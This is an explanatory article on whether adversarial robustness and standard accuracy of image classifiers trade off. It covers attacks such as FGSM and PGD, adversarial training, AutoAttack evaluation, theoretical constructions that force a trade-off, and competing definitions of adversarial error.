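# Whether adversarial robustness and accuracy are fundamentally in tension

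## Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and three meanings of a trade-off

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly to cause a mistake. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". An ordinary network can label nearly every picture in a test set correctly and still mislabel most of them after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers can train networks that withstand such changes much better, but these networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, comes from a shortage of training data, or is a fault of current methods.

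### Adversarial examples

The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. A well-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, had labelled "panda", and GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon". The pattern changed each pixel value by about one step on the 256-step scale that digital images commonly use. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels.

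To build the pattern, the three researchers worked out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, the number that training drives down and that is high when the network is wrong. They then moved every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. Its strength comes from the number of pixels. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, and for a photograph n can exceed a hundred thousand. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because the changes mostly cancel.

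Training with random noise also gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with one of two kinds of random noise added, and the networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### The two accuracies

Robust accuracy depends on which changes an attacker may make to an image. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the perturbation set contains every δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε, the perturbation radius. Most papers measure size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

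Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers. With those numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, about 0.031, so an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The usual ℓ2 radius is 0.5. A robustness figure means little without its norm and radius, because each of these limits allows changes that the other forbids. An attacker can change a single value by half its range under the ℓ2 limit but not under the ℓ∞ limit. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 is allowed under the ℓ∞ limit, but that change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 radius.

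For a classifier f, and an image x with label y drawn at random from the data distribution, the two measures are:

standard accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Researchers estimate both accuracies as shares of a test set. Other writers call standard accuracy "clean" or "natural" accuracy, and robust accuracy "adversarial" accuracy. The second formula holds the label y fixed across the whole perturbation set. Some theorists reject this choice, and it matters for several of the proofs.

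Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the perturbation set includes δ = 0 (no change), so an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier also gets it right unaltered. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) states the same inequality in terms of errors and notes that the two errors are equal when ε is zero. The inequality holds for every classifier on every dataset, so it cannot be evidence of a trade-off. A network with 87% standard and 47% robust accuracy has a 40-point gap, but that gap alone does not show whether robust training lowered its standard accuracy.

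### Adversarial training, PGD and AutoAttack

Ordinary training searches for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. In adversarial training the trainer minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

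In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the loss of a fixed network. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that loss. For each small batch of images, the training program searches for a harmful δ, adds it to the images, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The search starts at a random point in the perturbation set, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest point in the set if the step has left it, and repeats. Their CIFAR-10 training used seven steps of two pixel levels each, within a radius of eight levels.

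Researchers also use PGD to test finished networks, but it cannot fully check robust accuracy, which requires a right answer under every allowed change. At 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so the number of allowed images can have more than 3,700 digits, and an attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. When the attack finds no error, the network may be robust at that image or the search may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper estimate of the true value. The same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

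Some of the misses are systematic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced them partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, the loss it usually maximizes. As a network's confidence in the correct label approaches 1, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD that maximized cross-entropy, but only 40.22% when other attacks were added.

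Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- PGD on cross-entropy, with a step size that adjusts itself
- the same self-adjusting PGD on a loss that rescaling does not affect
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients

A network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The figure for a network by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the figure for another defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

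A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given image will alter the network's answer, so the certified share of a test set is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one handwritten-digit network, Croce and Hein cite a verified bound of 93.32% and measured 93.96% with AutoAttack, which places the true value between the two. Such close agreement is unusual because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, certificates are often conservative.

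### What counts as a trade-off

A trade-off is a relation between classifiers in which the one with the best standard accuracy does not have the best robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. Points are distributed uniformly on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of width ε. All points in the first strip are negative, all points in the second are positive, and the labels keep alternating along the line.

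The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label for each input, which gives it the highest standard accuracy possible for a known distribution. That accuracy may be below 100%, because even this classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs. On the striped line, it follows the strips and has 100% standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy is zero because a change of size ε can move any point into a strip of the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both measures, because half the points are positive and no attacker can change its answer. That is the best robust accuracy possible here, and reaching it requires giving up 50 percentage points of standard accuracy.

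Other distributions don't require this choice. Suppose all negative points lie between 0 and 0.4 and all positive ones between 0.6 and 1. A cut at 0.5 then has 100% standard and robust accuracy for any ε below 0.1. A cut at 0.41 also has 100% standard accuracy, so both cuts are Bayes-optimal, but with ε = 0.05 an attacker can push negative points just below 0.4 across the second cut.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) defines the Bayes-optimal classifier as the one that minimises ordinary error, and its robust counterpart as the one that minimises error under attack. The robust counterpart therefore has the highest robust accuracy possible for the distribution. Both classifiers depend on the distribution, and the robust one also depends on the norm and ε. Neither depends on a training set or a particular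 kind of network.

Nobody knows the true distribution of real images, and the debate began from a comparison of trained networks. In an early result on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84%, though they also remarked that no model had yet resisted attack while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, however, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reported 95.29% standard accuracy for an ordinary wide residual network. They listed the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.30% standard accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under twenty steps of PGD, while their own re-run of the method gave 85.49% standard accuracy. They also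 trained a network with a penalty on its gradients, a milder defence. It kept 95.34% standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy was zero.

Those figures are now out of date, but the loss was roughly eight to ten points, and a similar loss remains. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) finds that CIFAR-10 networks built to be robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 average 7.6 points lower in standard accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture.

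### Three claims about the loss

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether the drop in standard accuracy comes from the training method or inevitably follows from pursuing two different goals. Saying that robustness and accuracy are "in tension" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

**No accurate and robust classifier exists.** This is a claim about the data distribution and the perturbation set, and the striped line illustrates it. If it holds for photographs, better algorithms will not help, and the trade-off is a population trade-off, meaning that it remains even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues construct a distribution with this property and stress that the Bayes-optimal classifier for it is not robust. The claim is trivially true for large enough radii. Mądry and colleagues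 point out that an attacker who may move every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey one. A classifier assigns a single label to the grey picture, so on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. It is an open question whether the claim holds at radii such as 8/255, at which people still see the same object. Any classifier that is both robust and accurate would refute it, and many researchers consider human vision to be one. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use details to which people are insensitive.

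**A good classifier exists, but nobody can learn it from the available data.** Tens of thousands of training images may be enough to learn how to label ordinary images but too few to learn how to label everything near them. This finite-sample trade-off should shrink as the training set grows. A proof that robust learning needs more examples supports this claim but has no bearing on whether a good classifier exists.

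**The data suffice, but current methods fail to find the classifier.** In the example of the two separated groups, a training procedure that stops at the cut at 0.41 fails in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this possibility in 2014. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent any function to any desired precision, including robust ones, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find them. They thought that more powerful optimisation might one day remove the conflict. The failure can also come from the choice of model. Morris and colleagues trace one earlier line of explanation to families of classifiers too simple to contain a robust and accurate member, which an engineer can replace with a richer family.

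A drop in accuracy from 95% to 87% in a training experiment is compatible with all three claims, because the experiment shows only what one method achieved with one training set. The drop may also have more than one cause. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a point or two might be unavoidable, while more data or a better method could recover the rest.

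## Proofs that some data distributions force a trade-off

Proving that no classifier can have both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy requires an exact description of the data. Nobody can give one for photographs, so theorists define artificial distributions and calculate the best possible accuracy of each kind. The striped line is a simple example, but few real problems have labels that alternate like that. Tsipras and colleagues chose a distribution closer to what they suspected image data is like, in which a classifier can use one feature that strongly predicts the label or many features that each predict it weakly.

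### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p
- the other d features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

In the running example, p = 0.95 and η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature matches the label's sign only 51.2% of the time.

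Averaging the d weak features makes them useful, because the average still has mean ηy but a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, the mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the side of the correct label. The sign of the average is therefore right with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time.

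Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 in the example. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features is then centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so its sign is right in only about 0.1% of cases. Each change is small compared with the feature's noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, but all 10,000 changes shift the average in the same direction. The attacker can't change the sign of x₁, because its value is +1 or −1 and can move by only 0.06. The classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

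Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the others non-robust features. A robust feature still predicts the label after any allowed change, while a non-robust feature predicts it only on unaltered inputs.

The Bayes-optimal classifier combines the two kinds of evidence in a weighted sum of x₁ and the weak features. For p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, its standard accuracy is 99.95%, but its accuracy under the same attack is about 0.6%. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that no combination of the two kinds of evidence can do well on both measures.

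### The proof for every classifier

By the theorem, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most (p/(1 − p))·δ against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε of at least 2η.

Robust accuracy requires a correct answer under every allowed change, so it cannot exceed the accuracy under any one of them. It is therefore enough to study the attack that subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature. Let G₊ and G₋ be the distributions of the weak features when y = +1 and y = −1, respectively. The attack swaps G₊ and G₋ and leaves x₁ unchanged.

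For any classifier, only four probabilities matter here. Let p₊₋ be the probability that it answers +1 when x₁ is positive and the weak features come from G₋, and define p₊₊, p₋₊ and p₋₋ the same way, with the sign of x₁ first.

When y = +1, the weak features come from G₊ and x₁ is positive with probability p, so the classifier is right with probability p·p₊₊ + (1 − p)·p₋₊. When y = −1, it is right if it does not answer +1, which has probability p(1 − p₋₋) + (1 − p)(1 − p₊₋). The two labels are equally common, so

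standard accuracy = ½ [ p·p₊₊ + (1 − p)·p₋₊ + p(1 − p₋₋) + (1 − p)(1 − p₊₋) ]

The attack swaps G₊ and G₋, which flips the second sign in every term:

attacked accuracy = ½ [ p·p₊₋ + (1 − p)·p₋₋ + p(1 − p₋₊) + (1 − p)(1 − p₊₊) ]

Two abbreviations shorten both lines:

a = (1 − p₊₊) + p₋₋

b = (1 − p₋₊) + p₊₋

Half of a is the classifier's rate of disagreement with the evidence when x₁ and the weak features point to the same label. Half of b is the rate at which it follows x₁ when they point to different labels. In these terms,

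standard accuracy = 1 − ½ [ p·a + (1 − p)·b ]

attacked accuracy = ½ [ (1 − p)·a + p·b ]

The two aims conflict over b. On unaltered data, x₁ and the weak features disagree on a fraction 1 − p of inputs, where x₁ is wrong. After the attack, they disagree on a fraction p of inputs, where x₁ is right. Following x₁ when they disagree therefore lowers standard accuracy and raises accuracy under attack.

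Suppose the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ. The formula for standard accuracy then gives p·a + (1 − p)·b ≤ 2δ. Because p is at least ½, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p), and a cannot be negative. Replacing the factor 1 − p in the attacked accuracy by this larger number gives

attacked accuracy ≤ ½ [ (p²/(1 − p))·a + p·b ] = (p/(1 − p)) · ½ [ p·a + (1 − p)·b ] ≤ (p/(1 − p))·δ

which completes the proof.

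For p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches. The 19% figure can also be found by counting. The two kinds of evidence disagree in 5% of unaltered inputs, and a classifier with a 1% error rate can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of those. After the attack they disagree in 95% of inputs, and following x₁ in a fifth of those gives 19% accuracy.

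The proof applies to any classifier, from a linear rule to a deep network of any size, even if its designer knows the distribution perfectly, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. Some other proofs are narrower. Morris and colleagues describe an older example in which the trade-off holds only for linear classifiers, and Preetum Nakkiran built cases in which a robust and accurate classifier exists but is too complex for simple models to represent.

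Tsipras and colleagues also prove what happens when a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises inputs on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it, is trained on this distribution. With p no higher than 0.975 and η at least 4/√d, minimising the ordinary loss over the whole distribution gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss under attack puts zero weight on every weak feature, because the attack makes each one point to the wrong label on average. The resulting classifier has standard and robust accuracy both equal to p. More data would not lead ordinary training to this robust classifier, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

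### Classes of unequal size

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found a trade-off that does not depend on dividing features into strong and weak ones. Their data come from a Gaussian mixture, in which the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution around that class's mean, with the same spread in every direction. The attacker's ℓ2 radius is less than half the distance between the two class means.

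One dimension is enough to see the effect. Let the class means be +1 and −1, the variance 1 and the perturbation radius 0.5. A classifier answers "positive" when x exceeds a threshold c. If a share π of the inputs is positive, then

standard accuracy = π·Φ(1 − c) + (1 − π)·Φ(1 + c)

robust accuracy = π·Φ(0.5 − c) + (1 − π)·Φ(0.5 + c)

The attacker pushes positive points down by 0.5 and negative points up by 0.5, which has the same effect as moving the class means to +0.5 and −0.5. For means of +m and −m, the best threshold is ln((1 − π)/π)/(2m).

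When the classes are equally likely, the logarithm is zero, so a threshold of 0 maximizes both standard accuracy, at 84.1%, and robust accuracy, at 69.1%. There is no trade-off despite the 15-point gap, because the same classifier is best on both measures.

If only 20% of the inputs are positive, the logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39. The best threshold for standard accuracy is half of that, 0.69, while the best for robust accuracy is 1.39.

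| Threshold | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Positives right, unaltered | Positives right, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35.0% | 18.8% |

The threshold moves because an attack can push points across it from either side, and more of those points belong to the larger class. At c = 0.69, raising the threshold slightly protects negative points near 0.19 from attack and exposes positive points near 1.19. The negative points are twice as dense, so robust accuracy rises. However, accuracy on the rare class falls, and the robust classifier recognises barely a third of that class even without an attack. A classifier that always predicts "negative" is 80% accurate with or without an attack. Under attack, the Bayes-optimal threshold is less accurate than this, and the robust threshold is only 1.4 points more accurate.

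These figures compare thresholds, but Dobriban and colleagues prove that no other kind of classifier can beat them. Their proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-line gains the least probability when its edge moves outward by ε. For any classifier, they replace the region where it answers "negative" with a half-line that contains the same share of the positive class. An attacker can push no more positive points into the half-line than into the original region. They do the same for the region where the classifier answers "positive". The two half-lines cover the whole line and generally overlap, so one can shrink them until they meet at a single threshold, which only reduces the errors. This threshold is therefore at least as good as the original classifier on both measures. The same argument works in any number of dimensions,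 with a flat boundary in place of the threshold.

In the example, the best attainable combinations range from 88.8% standard and 79.2% robust accuracy to 86.3% standard and 81.4% robust accuracy, regardless of the model, computing power or amount of data. Maximizing robust accuracy therefore lowers standard accuracy by 2.5 points, far less than in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. Unequal class sizes cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common.

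Dobriban and colleagues consider three classes with normal distributions placed in a row, containing 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. They show a case in which a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower error under attack than the Bayes-optimal classifier. The middle class has boundaries on both sides, so an attacker can push its points out in either direction. A small change in the attack radius or the class means can make the best robust classifier stop predicting the middle class.

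### Features with unequal noise

Two Gaussian classes of equal size give no trade-off when the noise is the same in every direction, but they do when the noise differs between features. For example, one feature might have class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has class means of +0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second feature predicts the label better because its means lie two standard deviations from zero rather than one. But an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 can shift its mean for positive inputs from +0.2 to −0.1, and its sign then matches the label only about 16% of the time.

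The Bayes-optimal classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the faint feature 20 times the weight of the other feature. The best robust classifier adds a constant τ to every variance before dividing, and τ grows with the attacker's radius. Here τ is about 0.3, which lowers the faint feature's weight below the other's. Standard accuracy drops from 98.7% to 87.8%, and robust accuracy rises from 32.6% to 78.0%. The classes are equally common, so the whole effect comes from the unequal noise.

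*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that adversarial training also leads to this loss in linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the architecture behind current language models. The transformer receives labelled examples from a new classification task, then an unlabelled input that an attacker may have altered, and it must label that input without further training. Each task is a Gaussian mixture like the one above, randomly rotated.

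The theorem assumes unlimited training tasks with unlimited examples in each. Adversarial training then produces a transformer with a strictly higher standard error than the best possible if the attacker's radius is above zero and the directions that carry information about the label have at least two different noise levels. If they all have the same noise level, the transformer achieves the best possible standard error. The standard and robust classifiers can coincide only if one set of weights is a multiple of the other, which requires λ/(λ + τ) to be the same for every variance λ. This is impossible when τ is above zero and there are two different variances.

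Kumano assumes that the two classes are equally common and that all tasks share one mean and one noise structure. The attacker's ℓ2 radius must be smaller than the length of the mean, and the transformer needs at least as many layers as there are relevant noise levels. The loss function must be smooth, convex and decreasing, like the logistic loss. Kumano acknowledges that the analysis applies only to Gaussian tasks of this kind.

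Kumano also trained ordinary, non-linear six-layer transformers on two-class image-classification tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell less, from 78.0% to 74.6%, and robust accuracy rose more, from 23.8% to 62.4%. These figures, like other training results but unlike the theorem, are compatible with all three explanations of the loss of accuracy.

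### Results for broader classes of data

All these proofs depend on a particular formula for the data. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derives a bound that holds for any distribution and any norm. Its only requirement is that the loss obeys a weak form of the triangle inequality, and counting mistakes satisfies this. For classification the main part of the bound is

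standard error + robust error ≥ share of inputs whose answer an allowed change can alter

If changing an input can alter the classifier's answer, the classifier gives at least two answers near that input, and at most one of them matches the label. So either the answer on the unaltered input is wrong, or an attacker can produce a wrong one. For the averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker can alter the answer on 99.87% of inputs, so the error rates on unaltered and attacked inputs must add up to at least 99.87%. The sum also cannot fall below the probability that two labels drawn independently for the same input differ, which measures how ambiguous the data are.

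This general bound applies to one classifier at a time, so it produces a trade-off only where every classifier with nearly the best standard accuracy leaves many inputs close to its decision boundary. If a single accurate classifier keeps its boundary away from the data, it can also be robust without violating the bound. Bahmani likewise states that robustness requires giving up some accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth.

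In linear regression, we can calculate when the condition holds. Suppose an outcome equals a weighted sum of uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, plus noise with standard deviation σ, and let the weights have Euclidean length L. An attacker who can change the inputs by up to ε in ℓ2 norm can shift the correct model's prediction by up to εL. This shift is much larger than the unavoidable noise when ε is much larger than σ/L. Smaller weights would reduce the shift, but the model would then miss part of the real signal. Robustness at such radii therefore reduces accuracy, unless the noise is so strong that even the best prediction is poor.

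Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume smoothness conditions on the data instead of a specific formula. The inputs fill a cube with a density that is nowhere close to zero, and the probability of a positive label changes smoothly across it. They also limit how many inputs have labels that are almost equally likely to be positive or negative. Under these assumptions, they show that the best robust error in the worst case exceeds the best standard classification error by a definite amount, even for someone who knows the distribution.

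The proof uses small regions in which the more probable label changes. Suppose the probability of a positive label is slightly above one half on a stretch of width h and slightly below it on a neighbouring stretch, with a deviation of about h in each. A classifier that gives both stretches the same label loses about h × h = h² in standard accuracy. One that switches labels between them creates a boundary, and an attacker with radius r can flip its predictions within r of that boundary, which reduces robust accuracy by about r. The classifier with the best standard accuracy makes every such switch, while a robust classifier does better to ignore stretches narrower than about √r. For a radius of 0.01, that means stretches narrower than about 0.1, ten times the radius. The construction works like a smoothed version of the striped line. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that every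 smooth distribution, or a typical one, contains many such regions.

### From constructions to images

These proofs refute the claim that enough data and a good enough algorithm will always produce a classifier with both the best accuracy and the best robustness. Whether photographs resemble any of the constructions is an empirical question. For photographs to match the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust feature must mislabel some inputs, the faint features must indicate the correct label in those cases, and the attacker must be able to reverse the faint features. If the robust feature x₁ always matched the label (p = 1), it alone would give perfect standard and robust accuracy.

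Tsipras and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in handwritten digits by training linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens. They compared each pixel's weight with its correlation with the label. Ordinary training gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain level of correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels and gradually added weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, adding pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. These results match the construction well, but they cover only linear classifiers on two digits and do not rule out a non-linear classifier that is both accurate and robust on the same images.

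The construction fits CIFAR-10 less well. Its robust classifier scores 95% with and without attack, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues drops from 87% to about 44% under AutoAttack. The construction's combination of one dependable feature and many fragile ones might explain the network's lower standard accuracy, but it doesn't explain the much larger drop under attack, so something else must also affect real networks.

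Other constructions give the opposite result. Bahmani describes work by Javanmard and Mehrabi, who suppose that a few hidden variables generate all the features of an input. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can move an input with d features by a Euclidean distance of at most ε√d (1.74 for CIFAR-10, as calculated earlier). If a unit change in any hidden variable moves the input much further than that, the attacker can barely disturb the hidden variables. In their models, the gap between the standard and robust error of the Bayes-optimal classifier then vanishes as d grows. Photographs plausibly have some of this structure, since lighting, pose and shape affect many pixels at once. Bahmani warns against generalising from simple models, since in most of them a linear or other simple classifier is nearly optimal.

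The data models that produce a trade-off have classes that overlap or touch. Critics object that the classes in image datasets are well separated, so a decision boundary could lie far from every image.

Tsipras and colleagues are cautious about images. They say that the observed loss is "possibly" a sign of the tension they prove, and they acknowledge that they constructed their example so that no classifier has more than 99% accuracy on both measures. Many believe that people are such classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues reply that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for some benchmark, current networks may still owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features, which robust training would stop them from using. This may well be true, but with this reply they give up the claim that no such classifier exists. They are instead describing a limitation of current networks,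 which better training or better models might overcome.

Their example also depends on what counts as a mistake. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so someone who knew the distribution perfectly and took the altered input for an ordinary one would choose the other label more than 99% of the time. Robust accuracy still counts that choice as a mistake, because it is defined by the original label.

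## How the definition of an adversarial error changes the answer

Some researchers attribute the apparent trade-off to counting a prediction as an error whenever it differs from the label the input had before the attack. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8, a classifier that predicts "8" loses robust accuracy, even though its prediction is arguably correct. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that the field has no universally agreed definition of the risk from attacks. At least four definitions are in use, and the same classifiers can rank in opposite orders depending on which one is applied.

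### Four definitions

Suppose that every input x has one true label c(x), that h is the classifier, and that an attacker may replace x with any x′ within distance ε. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what each one compares with the new prediction h(x′). An input counts as an error in these cases:

- corrupted-instance error: h(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′, so the new prediction differs from the original label
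- prediction-change error: h(x′) ≠ h(x) for some x′, so the prediction changes, whether or not it was right
- error-region error: h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′, so the prediction is wrong about the altered input's own label
- label-respecting error: h(x) = c(x), but some x′ with the same true label has h(x′) ≠ c(x)

Robust accuracy, as used so far, is 100% minus the corrupted-instance error. Mądry and colleagues use this definition, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still uses it. Diochnos and colleagues trace the prediction-change definition to early work by Szegedy and others. It needs no labels, which suits work that keeps robustness and accuracy separate, such as *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020). Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues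 also prefer it in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), where they call it "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball". The label-respecting definition comes from Suggala, Prasad and colleagues in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018).

If no allowed change alters the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), so corrupted-instance error and error-region error are identical. Label-respecting error then equals either of them minus the standard error. If the classifier also labels every unaltered input correctly, all four definitions give the same error.

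Prediction-change error differs from the other definitions because a classifier can keep the same prediction under attack and still be wrong. In *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, Merkli, Bielik and colleagues report that networks trained for robustness are often robust but inaccurate on many inputs. Diochnos and colleagues give an example that can be calculated exactly, in which the inputs are random strings of bits and each rule answers "yes" only when every bit on its list is 1. A rule that lists 20 bits almost always answers "no", and an attacker needs to flip ten bits on average to change its answer. If the true rule lists only two bits, the attacker needs at most three flips to reach an input that the 20-bit rule gets wrong.

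### The striped line under each definition

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a line is divided into strips of length ε with alternating labels. This example forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when robustness is measured by corrupted-instance error, but the other definitions give different results. The table compares the Bayes-optimal classifier, one that always predicts "positive", and one that follows the strips but places every boundary a twentieth of a strip too far right. The figures for the last classifier are approximate and assume many strips.

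| Classifier | Standard | Corrupted-instance | Prediction-change | Error-region | Label-respecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shifted cuts | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

When an attacker moves a point into the next strip, the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer no longer matches the original label but is correct for the new position, so its error-region error is zero. The constant classifier has lower corrupted-instance error than the Bayes-optimal one but much higher error-region error, because every point is within ε of a negative strip. Both have zero label-respecting error, so under that definition they differ only in standard error.

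Gourdeau and colleagues give a similar example with bits. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true function has 100% corrupted-instance error. They consider this a serious defect in the corrupted-instance definition.

The shifted cuts show a difficulty with the error-region definition. This classifier is right 95% of the time, but every point is within ε of one of its narrow zones of mistakes. Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar result for uniformly random strings of n bits, whatever the true labels and the classifier. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings, an attacker can reach a mistake from half of them by flipping about 1.17√n bits, which is 117 bits for n = 10,000. Under this definition, a perfect classifier is perfectly robust, so the two goals no longer conflict,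 but robustness on such data requires extremely high accuracy. Diochnos and colleagues say that their result does not cover the distributions that generate images.

All of this assumes that each input has a single true label. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the same input can have either label, so c(x) does not exist. Corrupted-instance error is still defined, because it uses the label that came with the input, and prediction-change error needs no label. The other two definitions need a substitute for c(x), naturally the Bayes-optimal label. The Bayes-optimal classifier then has no error-region or label-respecting error, even though its robust accuracy is only about 0.6% in the earlier example. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error-region error above 99%, because the attacker can nearly always change the input so that its Bayes-optimal label contradicts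 that feature.

Which result matters depends on what the label describes. Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish between a classifier's fidelity to the true labelling and its sensitivity to corrupted inputs. Suppose a label records which road sign stood in front of a camera. Editing the picture afterwards does not change the sign, so the original label stays correct, and a trade-off in corrupted-instance error is a real drawback. If the label instead describes what the picture shows, a sufficiently altered picture deserves a new label, and it makes little sense to penalise the classifier for giving it.

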